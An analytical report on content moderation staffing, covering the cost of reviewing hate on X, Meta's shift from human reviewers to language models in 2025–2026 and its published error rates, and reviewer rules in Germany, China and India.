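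In English, preventing exposure is much cheaper than finding every hateful tweet because few hateful tweets attract attention. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the random samples had no engagement after ten minutes, and the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. In German, however, preventing 80% of exposure costs more than reviewing 80% of hateful tweets. The two estimates come from different samples, and a few popular tweets with low hate scores could be enough to reverse the order.

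The English target looks within reach. It requires about 1,130 positions, while 31% of X's 2,294 English-speaking moderators is about 710. This overstates X's English-language capacity, because the 2,294 includes its German and Arabic speakers. Reaching the target in all eight languages would take more than nine times X's entire reported team.

Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines regulators can impose. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover, while moderating English tweets worldwide would cost 1.3%. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which applied in 2022, capped fines at 50 million euros (about 52.5 million dollars), two and a half times the cost of moderating German tweets. The DSA's limit is 6% of turnover, and moderating French and German tweets together would cost 0.8%. Moderating all eight languages would cost 7.9%, which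 is above the DSA's limit and not reliably below the UK's, but no single regulator is responsible for all eight.

The researchers conclude from this that existing fines are "already high enough to make moderation the rational choice". That holds only if a company expects to pay them. If avoiding a fine were the only motive, spending 21 million dollars a year on German moderation would make sense only if it cut the yearly chance of the maximum German fine by at least 40 percentage points. The equivalent figure for English is 13 points. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement has lagged. The first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against X in December 2025, concerned its verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its handling of hate speech. The threat of a German fine had no visible effect in the audit. Only 12 of the 74 hateful German tweets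 were gone after five months, a slightly smaller share than the average for all languages.

### Is money the obstacle?

The paper's abstract attributes persistent hate to "resource allocation, not technical limits". The simulation supports this less firmly than the wording suggests, partly because of how it measures exposure. It uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to help choose which tweets moderators read and to measure the exposure they prevent. That engagement has already happened by the time it can be used for ranking, so the estimate is valid only if early engagement predicts a tweet's later audience well. A hateful tweet that gets no engagement in its first ten minutes but later goes viral is given zero priority and counted as zero harm. Testing the ranking against views over the following days would probably give a lower figure for the exposure prevented.

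The simulation also ranks the whole day's tweets together, whereas real moderators would have to act within minutes, at any hour, without knowing what will arrive later. It includes only the cost of pay, so training, management and software would be extra. But a platform knows much about an account's history and can train a classifier on its own past decisions, which could reduce how many tweets people need to read. The net effect is unclear. Statistical uncertainty alone means the English cost could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.7% of revenue, and the estimate for all eight languages was 2.9% in an earlier version of the paper but is 7.9% in the current one.

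The data are also old, and they cover only the text of public tweets, not private messages or hateful images. After the takeover, Musk loosened the rules and reinstated accounts that Twitter had suspended (Stray, 2026, *What the Data Says About Content Moderation on X*). Reinstated accounts did not distort the audit, since none of the hateful tweets came from an account known to have been reinstated. The staffing figures date from a year after the tweets, when X had already cut its workforce, so they cannot show that Twitter was short of reviewers in September 2022. X then cut its number of moderators by almost another 20%, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*.

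A field experiment provides better evidence that attention was scarce. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly selected hateful tweets to Twitter, which made the company more likely to remove them. This suggests that at least some hateful tweets stayed online because nobody had brought them to Twitter's attention, not because the company had judged them acceptable. More reviewers with a well-ranked queue could have found such tweets without waiting for a report.

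For English and German, money therefore looks like the main obstacle, since the classifiers rank tweets well enough for a moderate number of reviewers to do the remaining work. Perspective API ranked hateful tweets much less accurately in Arabic and Turkish, so reviewers would have to read far more non-hateful tweets to find each hateful one. These two languages account for much of the 7.9%. A platform could pay for that extra reading, but a better Arabic classifier might achieve the same reduction with far fewer reviewers.

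## Meta's replacement of reviewers with AI, 2025 to 2026

Meta chose better models rather than more reviewers, which US law allowed. No federal statute requires a person to review moderation decisions, and neither do the general moderation laws that some states have passed. A few states regulate particular complaints more closely, such as reports of child abuse images. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and what the platforms remove in good faith, whether a person or a program made the decision.

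States have tried to regulate how platforms moderate content. A 2021 Texas law gives users of the largest platforms a right to appeal and sets a deadline of 14 working days, but it lets platforms use software to decide the appeal. A 2022 California law would have required platforms to disclose how often staff and software each acted on categories such as hate speech. X sued, and in 2025 the state agreed not to enforce that part. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the Texas law and a similar Florida law back to the lower courts and indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show. A state law requiring platforms to keep human reviewers would probably face the same First Amendment objection.

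The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image and a short statement that the person did not consent. Software can handle all of these steps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against platforms that miss the deadline, but the Act protects those that remove a lawful image in good faith and gives the uploader no right of appeal. A cautious company therefore has little legal reason to pay someone to check a request before removing the image.

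The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so Meta's public promises about human review could, in principle, bind it more tightly than any US moderation law does.

### From fewer removals to fewer reviewers

The first change, in January 2025, reduced the role of software. Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme and stop using automation to find and remove hate speech, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moderation cuts allow for most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram*. Meta would concentrate its automated searches on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Zuckerberg called this a "trade-off" in which Meta would miss more violations but take down fewer innocent posts.

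For the remaining rules, Meta now depended more on users to report violations, and people or software still had to judge those reports. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, used Instagram's ordinary reporting tool to report 150 accounts and 103 posts that it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. The ADL chose and judged the items itself, so the 7% removal rate does not show how often Instagram acts on valid reports. However, Instagram replied to 20 of the reports that it lacked the capacity to review them, which is direct evidence of a shortage.

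Meta responded by expanding its use of large language models for review. In May 2025, WYSU reported that Meta believed the models already outperformed people in some policy areas. That December, Meta said its newest models had detected celebrity impersonation, a common scam tactic, better than both its reviewers and its existing software. It also said it would need less human review wherever such models could do the work.

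On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on the outside contractors that had supplied many of its reviewers. These contractors include the consulting firm Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) planned to introduce the new AI systems "over the next few years", starting with work it considered better suited to software, such as repeatedly reviewing graphic content and pursuing drug sellers and scammers who keep changing tactics. The Oversight Board's co-chairs saw potential benefits, including sparing people from some of the most disturbing material and improving moderation in languages that platforms have neglected.

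The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. According to the Financial Times report of June 2026, language models had already taken over about half of all review requests, and Meta planned for them to handle more than 90% of requests for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the shift to 2025, so much of it would have happened before the March announcement. heise online gives no start date. Half of the requests does not necessarily mean half of the reviewers or working hours, because the models may have taken the quickest cases first.

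The Financial Times also reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the motive and cited better quality. Saving money and improving quality are compatible aims, but they would lead to different decisions in a language where the models perform slightly worse than people and cost far less.

In November 2026, Meta employees spoke anonymously to the Guardian about the results. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they described "skeleton teams", attempts to contact teams that no longer existed, and AI that misread context, particularly in languages other than English. Summaries of the Guardian's article disagree about the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams kept half or two-thirds of their staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*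 (2026) reports that they lost half or two-thirds.

### The decisions Meta leaves to people

Meta says that people will continue to write its rules, train and evaluate its models, measure performance and make the most complex and consequential decisions. It gives only two examples of such decisions: appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

Even on account appeals, Meta's two descriptions of the March plan differ. Meta says on its transparency website that people make "the final decision", but in its public announcement it says only that people will "play a key role in how we make" such decisions. Under the first wording, a person must decide an appeal before it is closed, while under the second it might be enough for an employee to set the policy for appeals or check a sample of them.

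Human reviewers could plausibly decide every account appeal. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Oversight Board member Michael McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts a year. If Meta disabled 2 billion, one in a thousand led to an appeal, and each appeal took a reviewer five minutes, the work would take about 167,000 hours a year, or roughly 90 full-time reviewers. If ten times as many people appealed, Meta would need about 900 reviewers.

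### What the published error rates measure

Meta began publishing worldwide precision with its figures for the third quarter of 2025. The table shows precision alongside the changes in prevalence (by views) that Meta has reported for two kinds of content. A dash means the reports' highlights included no figure.

| | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, Facebook | above 90% | – | about 91% |
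| Precision, Instagram | above 87% | – | about 92% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | – | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | – | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |

The share of Instagram's removals that were wrong fell substantially, from as much as 13% to about 8%. But Meta gives one average per platform across all rules, languages and ways of reaching a decision. Older classifiers make many of the removals, so the average does not show whether language models do better than the reviewers they replaced.

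Meta credits language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook, where it used them to close gaps in enforcement. It attributes the rise in violent content to world events, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Meta's new use of AI to measure prevalence could also explain part of any change since late 2025.

Meta has not published a count of its wrongful removals. It put them at less than 0.1% of everything users posted, which could mean up to 100 million in every hundred billion pieces of content. Meta also did not give a normal daily count or the length of the "very brief period" affected by the bug of late 2025, so nobody outside the company can work out how many posts the bug removed.

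The number of mistakes can also fall simply because a platform removes less:

Wrongful removals = removals × (1 − precision)

Suppose a platform removes a million posts a month with 90% precision, so 100,000 removals are wrong. It then stops searching for minor violations and removes only 500,000 posts a month. At the same precision, its mistakes fall by half. Even if precision drops to 85%, it makes only 75,000 mistakes, although each removal is more likely to be wrong than before. It also catches only 425,000 violations, down from 900,000.

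Meta reported fewer mistakes in the US in the first half of 2025, just after it narrowed what its software searched for, so the decrease is weak evidence that its decisions became more accurate. Precision is a better measure, but it can also rise when a platform changes what it enforces. If hate speech is harder to judge than spam, a platform that removes less hate speech will have higher average precision even if its models and reviewers have not improved.

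### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes than people

Meta's main evidence for replacing reviewers comes from its own tests. It says that, on average, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. Fewer removals cannot explain the drop in mistakes, because the systems also found more violations. However, the word "mistakes" makes the comparison hard to interpret.

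If the word means only wrongful removals, the models did better than the reviewers in both respects. But a missed violation is also a mistake, and if Meta counted those too, the models could have removed more innocent posts than the reviewers did. The table shows both readings for an invented test with 1,000 violating posts, of which reviewers catch 800.

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Innocent posts removed | Precision |
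|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 800 | 200 | 100 | 89% |
| Models, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals | 880 | 120 | 87 | 91% |
| Models, if it also includes missed violations | 880 | 120 | 141 | 86% |

In the last row, the models make 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers (261 compared with 300), but 41% more users wrongly lose a post. Meta's wording fits the first reading better, but the company has not published a definition.

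Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes is an average, so the results could differ widely between languages. Suppose 90% of the reviewers' mistakes occurred in widely spoken languages, where the models make 20% fewer, and the other 10% occurred in smaller languages, where the models make 50% more. The total would still be 13% fewer mistakes. Meta's figure and its employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be correct. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages, but a system that accepts posts in a language may still judge them badly.

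It is also unclear which humans the models outperformed. Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently does better than current methods. If the experienced reviewers supply the correct answers, the people who make 13% more mistakes are presumably ordinary reviewers, many of them contractors working quickly. Infobae points out that the published accounts omit how Meta ran the tests, what counted as an error and which languages were included.

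The Financial Times reported in June that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta gave the newspaper two figures, 13% and 10%, and five months later gave the Guardian the same figures as the result of its "latest tests". Either the newer tests came out almost exactly the same, or Meta repeated an older result. If the figures describe Gemini, they are weak evidence of how Muse Spark performs.

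Meta has released more striking results for particular tasks. In early tests, its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with more than 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, which no review team had caught. Scams and solicitation often leave clues in an account's behaviour, and software can compare far more clues than a person can. In one of Meta's examples, a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile each looked harmless to a reviewer but together revealed a stolen account. These results are good evidence for using AI against fraud, but much weaker evidence for using it to judge satire, reclaimed slurs or political speech, where decisions depend more on what a post means.

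If Meta's figures are accurate, the general improvement is useful but fairly small. If 10% of removals are wrong, a 13% reduction in the error rate would lower that to 8.7%. In the hate speech example above, using three reviewers instead of one cut wrongful removals by 86%, assuming their mistakes were independent. But three reviewers cost three times as much as one, while a model probably costs far less than one. Meta's test figures therefore support replacing reviewers mostly because of price and speed, with some gain in accuracy. They do not show that AI is more accurate than the best human review a platform could buy.

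### Complaints from inside and outside the company

The employees who spoke to the Guardian made two claims that average precision cannot confirm or refute. They said a faulty model does more damage than a careless reviewer because it acts on far more posts before anyone notices. They also said users, even those who know somebody at Meta, now find it much harder to reach a person who can reverse a decision. The employees gave no error counts, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs have reason to be critical. But they are well placed to know whether teams that used to handle difficult cases still exist.

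Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries between January and June 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms, according to Infobae. The group had recorded 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose almost fivefold. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* attributes all 657 of the 2026 incidents to Meta, apparently by mistake.

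That rise need not mean that Meta restricted five times as many legitimate accounts. Repro Uncensored counts only the cases it learns about, and more people may have reported to it as it became better known. Its earlier counts, 81 incidents in 2024 and 210 in 2025, concerned groups working on gender, health and justice, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations accounts*. If the 2026 count covers a wider range of users, the totals are not comparable. Some of the decisions counted may also have been correct, and the group cannot tell which decisions AI made. Meta denied that censorship was increasing.

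In the group's data, only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal had a documented reply, and nobody knows whether a person wrote it. But unanswered appeals are not new. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes 2,828 appeals that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh submitted to Meta for users between 2021 and 2025, nearly half of which received no response. Most of that period came before Meta began replacing reviewers with language models, so the models cannot be the main reason for the missing responses.

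Instagram's suspension of the No Kings Coalition's account on 17 October 2026 was a prominent mistake that also had little to do with the new models. The coalition organises protests against President Trump, and the suspension came during nationwide demonstrations and an early-voting drive. Meta said a tool based on Anthropic's AI model Claude had been reading profiles and posts through the account at about four times the normal rate, and a security system had mistaken this for a bot. An automated review reversed the suspension about an hour later, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, though the organisers waited longer to regain control of the account.

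Software therefore both made the error and corrected it, possibly faster than a human appeal would have, but the hour still mattered to a group mobilising people that afternoon. The Oversight Board argued that the account should have been in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra checks for prominent accounts, and that this would probably have prevented the suspension (The National, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026). Checking suspensions in advance only for accounts where a mistake would do unusual harm would require far fewer people than reviewing every flag.

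### Disabled accounts and the Oversight Board

The Board had examined account bans four months earlier, in June 2026. Until then it could rule only on individual posts, but Meta referred an account ban to it as a pilot. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to disable the account permanently.

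People as well as software failed in this case. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist got a response only because she knew people who worked at Meta. Their first request for an internal review led Meta to remove an insulting post about her, and only their second led it to identify the threats. Meta had restricted the account ten times before banning it, but on Instagram this only stopped the user from broadcasting live. The Board criticised Meta for having no temporary suspension on Instagram between that mild penalty and a permanent ban.

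More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's conditions, and most described losing their own accounts. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child abuse material. Others reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human involvement. The commenters had a grievance and the Board called their experiences anecdotal, so the comments cannot show how often Meta wrongly disables accounts. But the reports of fast rejections conflict with Meta's statement that people make the final decision on such appeals, unless the bans predate that statement or human review comes later in the process.

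The Board wanted users to be able to explain in writing why a decision was wrong. It asked companies to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban, but did not ask for it in every appeal. It objected to companies expecting a different result from appeals that "run the same decision through the same automated process". Using a different model that reads the user's explanation would partly meet this objection, though two models trained on the same reviewers' decisions may well make the same mistakes. The Board also wanted platforms to publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules, which would help outsiders interpret the complaints.

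Because the case was a trial, the Board issued these points as principles for the whole industry rather than as formal recommendations to Meta. It still cannot accept users' appeals about accounts. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision, emphasised that the Board had upheld the ban and promised to publish its initial responses after a review. Engadget wrote in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that it was unclear whether Meta would make substantial changes.

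### Users in the EU

The DSA's rule on complaints requires Meta to involve people even when an EU user complains about a single post. Meta does not promise this to users elsewhere. If Meta complies, it should handle EU complaints differently from the process it describes publicly. But its March 2026 announcements describe one worldwide rollout with no separate arrangement for the EU, and they contain no evidence that European users get more human review than Americans do.

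## Removal deadlines and staffing quotas: Germany and China

Two older sets of rules are a better test of how a legal duty affects staffing. From 2018, Germany required large social networks to remove unlawful posts by fixed deadlines and publish how many people handled complaints. In 2019, an industry standard in China set a quota for short-video platforms of one reviewer for every thousand new videos a day.

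### Germany's 24-hour deadline

The German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017, after more than a million refugees had arrived and attacks on them had surged. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, had first asked platforms to remove hate speech voluntarily and was unhappy with the results. The Act covered 22 existing offences, including incitement to hatred and defamation, and created no new ones. It applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany.

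Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, explains how the German law worked. Once a user complained about a post, the platform had 24 hours to remove it if it was "manifestly unlawful" and up to seven days if the case was less clear. The government defined "manifestly" as needing no in-depth examination but did not specify what counted as in-depth. A platform that systematically failed to comply risked a fine of up to 50 million euros. Any platform with more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months.

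The Act did not require a person to make the decision, but Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all used human reviewers, who worked in two steps. They first checked a post against the platform's own rules and, if it broke them, removed it worldwide. If the post passed, they checked it against German criminal law and, if it failed, blocked it only in Germany. Few posts were removed at the second step. In the second half of 2022, Facebook removed 34,806 posts after complaints under the Act, but only 1,106 of them for breaking German law. The second step still needed different people. YouTube had a team working in two shifts around the clock, with company lawyers and outside criminal law firms to help with hard cases.

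The DSA displaced the Act for the largest platforms in August 2023 and for others in early 2024. It covers every kind of illegal content but has no 24-hour rule, and requires platforms only to handle reports promptly and carefully. A separate EU regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Online Hate Moderation* that platforms removed 60.6% of the posts reported in a 2025 monitoring exercise on hate speech, compared with about 64% in 2022, and that fast removals also became less common. These figures are for the whole EU, so they cannot show whether losing the deadline mattered in Germany.

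### How many people handled German complaints

In their reports, the platforms had to describe the staff who handled complaints. The 2018 figures below come from Heldt, and the 2022 figures come from *Status Quo of Specific Measures of Hosting Services for Content Moderation* (Goldhammer and Wiegand, 2023), a study for Germany's Federal Network Agency.

| | Staff, 2018 | Staff, late 2022 | Complaints, Jan–Jun 2018 | Complaints, Jul–Dec 2022 |
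|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | about 65 | 178 | 886 | 125,195 |
| YouTube | about 100 | 77 | 214,827 | 233,440 |
| Twitter | over 50 | 150 | 264,818 | 947,994 |

The three teams together grew from about 215 people to 405. Twitter's team roughly tripled while the complaints it received rose by a factor of 3.6. YouTube's team shrank by about a quarter even though its complaints rose slightly.

Facebook's count of 886 complaints in 2018 was low mostly because it was hard to complain. The company had put the form next to its legal notices, far from the posts, and warned users that a false statement could be punishable. The German authorities fined Facebook 2 million euros in 2019 for publishing incomplete complaint figures, and a 2021 amendment required platforms to make the form easy to reach from the post itself. Facebook's team was therefore probably larger in 2022 in large part because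 people could find the form. The team also appears to have served Instagram, which reported the same 178 people.

These staff counts are rough. Goldhammer and Wiegand converted them into full-time positions and divided the complaints by the number of positions. Assuming 125 working days in six months, that is about 12 complaints a day for each full-time reviewer at Facebook and Instagram, 36 at YouTube and 76 at Twitter. Industry experts told Goldhammer and Wiegand that real workloads differed far less. The companies had defined staff loosely, and some had counted people who were merely "available" for the work.

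The Act very likely created these specialised teams, since platforms would otherwise have had little reason to train people to assess complaints under German criminal law. It had much less effect on the total number of reviewers. Facebook's 65 people made up less than 0.5% of its roughly 15,000 moderators worldwide. The authorities also did not use fines to increase staffing. Like Facebook's fine, Telegram's 2022 fine of 5.125 million euros was for procedural failures. Tonneau and colleagues note that Telegram had no proper reporting channel and no legal representative in Germany.

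### Effects on hateful posts and hate crime

The Act could still have changed what people saw and did. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee. They scored each tweet's toxicity with Perspective API. They expected the Act to affect some users more than others, so they compared the two groups before and after it took effect in October 2017:

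Effect = change among more exposed users − change among other users

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a calmer news cycle. It gives the effect of the Act only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without it.

Among users whose earlier tweets were in the most toxic quarter, toxicity fell by 19% of the average score compared with other users. This is about the difference between a tweet saying that "refugee scum" must be removed from Germany and one saying that "these refugees" should get out. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), toxicity fell by only about 5%.

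The smaller estimate is probably the safer one. People selected because their tweets were unusually toxic in one period tend to look less extreme in the next, with or without the law. The researchers did not choose AfD followers by their past scores, so this problem affects that comparison much less. In both comparisons, they could collect only tweets that were still online, so the fall reflects both the removal of hateful tweets and any greater restraint by the people writing them.

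Jiménez Durán and colleagues studied the Act's effect on hate crime using 10,080 recorded anti-refugee incidents, mostly damage to refugee housing, across 4,466 German municipalities. They compared municipalities with many AfD followers on Facebook to those with few. For each additional standard deviation in followers per person, incidents fell by 1% more after the Act. The effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for those by individuals, and surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes towards refugees. The researchers conclude that the Act made attacks harder to organise but did not make people less hostile.

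The researchers also estimated the national effect by combining data from 21 other countries into a "synthetic" Germany whose hate crime had followed a similar path before the Act. After the Act, the real Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. This estimate is less secure because it includes the effects of anything else that changed in Germany at that time. The municipal comparison avoids that problem, and its municipalities had similar trends before the Act. However, attacks were already well below their 2016 peak and might have fallen furthest where the far right was strongest even without the Act. The result held when the researchers tested many such alternative explanations.

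In *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, Griffin reports that representatives of German civil society groups who worked with victims said the Act had barely affected how much hate speech people saw, and that its reporting tools did not help the communities under attack. Griffin argues that a system based on complaints misses hate that circulates among sympathetic readers, who have no reason to report it. These accounts are compatible with a 5% fall in average toxicity, since someone who receives threats every week could fail to notice a real change of that size. They also fit with the audit of Twitter in 2022, in which most hateful German tweets stayed up for months.

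None of this evidence isolates the effect of human reviewers. The study of tweets and crimes has no data on whether a person or software removed a post, so it is evidence that a threatened fine can change moderation, but not that additional reviewers produced the change.

### Wrongful removals and the industry's bill

Critics feared that platforms would delete anything doubtful, because the Act fined them for leaving unlawful posts up but not for removing lawful ones. *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights* still makes this argument against tight deadlines. Heldt, however, found no sign of mass deletion in the first reports, and later figures also suggest that platforms did not delete whatever users reported. In the second half of 2022, Facebook removed about 28 posts for every 100 complaints, Twitter took action on 16 and YouTube removed 14.

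Even a platform that rejects most complaints can remove posts wrongly. In the same period, Facebook upheld 3,173 objections, equal to 9.1% of the posts it had removed, and Instagram upheld 883, equal to 20.7%. By then both the author of a post and the person who had reported it could object, so some of these objections may have led to a removal instead of a restoration. If most came from authors, Instagram's removals were wrong quite often. Measuring how often removals under the Act were wrong would require an independent check of a random sample, and nobody has published one.

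*Moderating Without Censuring*, by Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, reports no significant fall in political discussion on Twitter or in the range of topics, either of which could have indicated self-censorship. It also reports that the number of people using the affected platforms rose. The paper leaves open whether users became more cautious over a longer period.

The best-known estimate of the Act's cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta. *Greater Internet Regulations*, from the association's Disruptive Competition Project, estimates that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter needed 441 people in 2022 to handle 2.7 million complaints. Only 5,138 of those complaints led to a removal that the platforms' own rules would not have required. The association put staff pay at $1,741 to $5,116 for each of these extra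 removals, or $9 million to $26 million in total. Tonneau and colleagues calculated a figure within that range, roughly $21 million, for moderating German hate on Twitter alone.

The cost per removal looks high because the association left out posts that broke the platforms' own rules, assuming that platforms would have removed them anyway. Some of those posts might have stayed up for weeks, or permanently, without a complaint or a deadline. By the association's own figures, about 423,000 complaints were justified under either the law or the platforms' rules. Divided among all of them, the pay comes to between 21 and 62 dollars per complaint.

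### China's two quotas

The China Netcasting Services Association set the Chinese quota for short videos in a standard published on 9 January 2019. The standard requires platforms to review every video before it goes out, along with its title, description and comments. *“最严”短视频审查新规*, a commentary by the Chinese law firm Guantao, quotes the staffing clause, under which the number of reviewers should be at least one thousandth of the number of new videos the platform broadcasts each day. Earlier rules required only a team suited to the size of the service.

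The association is formally an industry body whose members include Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, the video site Bilibili and state media, according to RADII's *Shamanic Rituals and Shaking Shoes*. But *China's strict short video policy* (Shen, 2019) reports that the state broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, governs the association. The regulator also promised to train the reviewers.

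Guantao concludes that the standard has no legal force. The association can publicly criticise or expel a member, and report suspected illegality to the authorities. The standard still carries weight in practice because officials use it as a reference when they enforce the law, and platforms need a state licence to show videos. The Xinjiang Radio and Television Bureau's draft regional rules, *自治区互联网视听节目服务机构管理办法（征求意见稿）*, cite the standard as one of their foundations. Beijing inspectors use the Municipal Radio and Television Bureau's checklist, *《网络视听节目服务内容和业务监督管理检查单》行政检查标准*, to check that platforms review content before broadcast and have a review team appropriate to the business. A platform that fails must correct the fault by a deadline.

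Suppose a platform broadcasts 10 million new videos a day:

Reviewers required = 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

If reviewers work five days out of seven, about 7,140 are on duty on any one day, and each has about 1,400 videos to review. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves 21 seconds per video, or less if they also review comments. A reviewer could glance at every video but could not watch many of them to the end.

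The standard does not appear to expect that. Guantao describes software screening everything first, publishing what looks harmless and sending the rest to people. If software clears 90% of the videos, each reviewer has 140 to check a day, with nearly three and a half minutes for each. A better classifier would give reviewers more time per video, but it would not lower the quota, which depends only on how many videos are published. A company following the standard literally could not use stronger models to employ fewer reviewers, as Meta is doing, unless people posted fewer videos.

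The second quota covers live-streaming and comes directly from the regulator. *Stronger management urged over livestreaming platforms* (Zhao, 2020) reports a notice on live shows and live selling that the National Radio and Television Administration released in November 2020. The notice requires at least one front-line reviewer for every 50 live rooms online and encourages stronger platforms to employ more. Platforms must also tell provincial regulators every quarter how many live rooms, hosts and reviewers they have. The notice is an administrative order, not a statute, but the body that issued it licenses the platforms, so ignoring it would be riskier than ignoring an association's standard. A reviewer who divided an hour equally among 50 rooms would see 72 seconds of each, so here too the reviewer depends on software or user reports to know where to look.

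### Hiring before the quota

The largest known wave of hiring came before either quota. In early 2018, Chinese regulators summoned video companies and ordered them to clean up. That April, state television criticised Kuaishou, a short-video app, and Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, for showing videos about pregnant teenagers. The authorities also shut down ByteDance's popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to expand the company's review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. Kuaishou said it would expand from about 2,000 reviewers to 5,000, and gave preference to members of the Communist Party and its Youth League.

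Short-video apps were also gaining users quickly. They passed 500 million active users in June 2018, about twice as many as a year earlier, according to figures that Guantao cites. Political pressure and audience growth are therefore enough to explain the hiring of 2018, and the 2019 standard may have formalized a staffing level that regulators had already begun to demand. The standard could still have discouraged later cuts, but testing that would require each company's reviewer numbers and daily video counts over several years.

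Bilibili's best-known expansion was instead a response to the death of one of its reviewers in February 2022. The reviewer had worked through the Lunar New Year holiday, and users accused the company of overworking its staff. Bilibili denied that the reviewer had worked overtime but said it would hire 1,000 more reviewers that year.

It is unclear whether AI has since reduced these teams, but their work is still expanding. China Daily's *每日一词* (2026) reports that in May 2026 China's internet regulator ordered platforms to make users label each short video before publishing it, check the labels on new videos, and fix missing ones on old videos. Software could do much of this checking, so the order may not create more jobs.

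More reviewers in China also means more censorship. Shen reports that the 2019 standard called for review teams with a "strong political sense". Its companion list bans 100 kinds of content. Some, such as sexual or violent videos, would break the rules of most platforms. Others include attacks on the political system, damage to the image of revolutionary leaders, threats to social stability and videos that promote a gloomy outlook on life. China Media Project's *A Short Take on China's Short Video Rules* (2021) reports that the association updated the list in December 2021 and that the association's charter commits it to "upholding socialist core values".

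The Chinese case complicates any claim that human review protects users. Precision and recall measure how well a platform enforces its rules, whatever those rules are. When a Chinese reviewer recognises a sarcastic joke about a leader that software has missed, recall improves, and the platform removes an opinion that would be lawful in most democracies. The reviewer's understanding of context, which elsewhere helps save satire from deletion, makes the censorship more thorough.

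### Human oversight in India's IT Rules

India combines deadlines with a looser duty to involve people. Under its IT Rules of 2021, social media companies with more than 5 million registered users should try to use automated tools against child abuse material, depictions of rape and copies of posts already removed. The companies must provide "appropriate human oversight" of these tools, including periodic reviews of how accurate and fair they are. The rules do not set a number of reviewers or require a person to look at each post, so a small team that audits the software could satisfy them.

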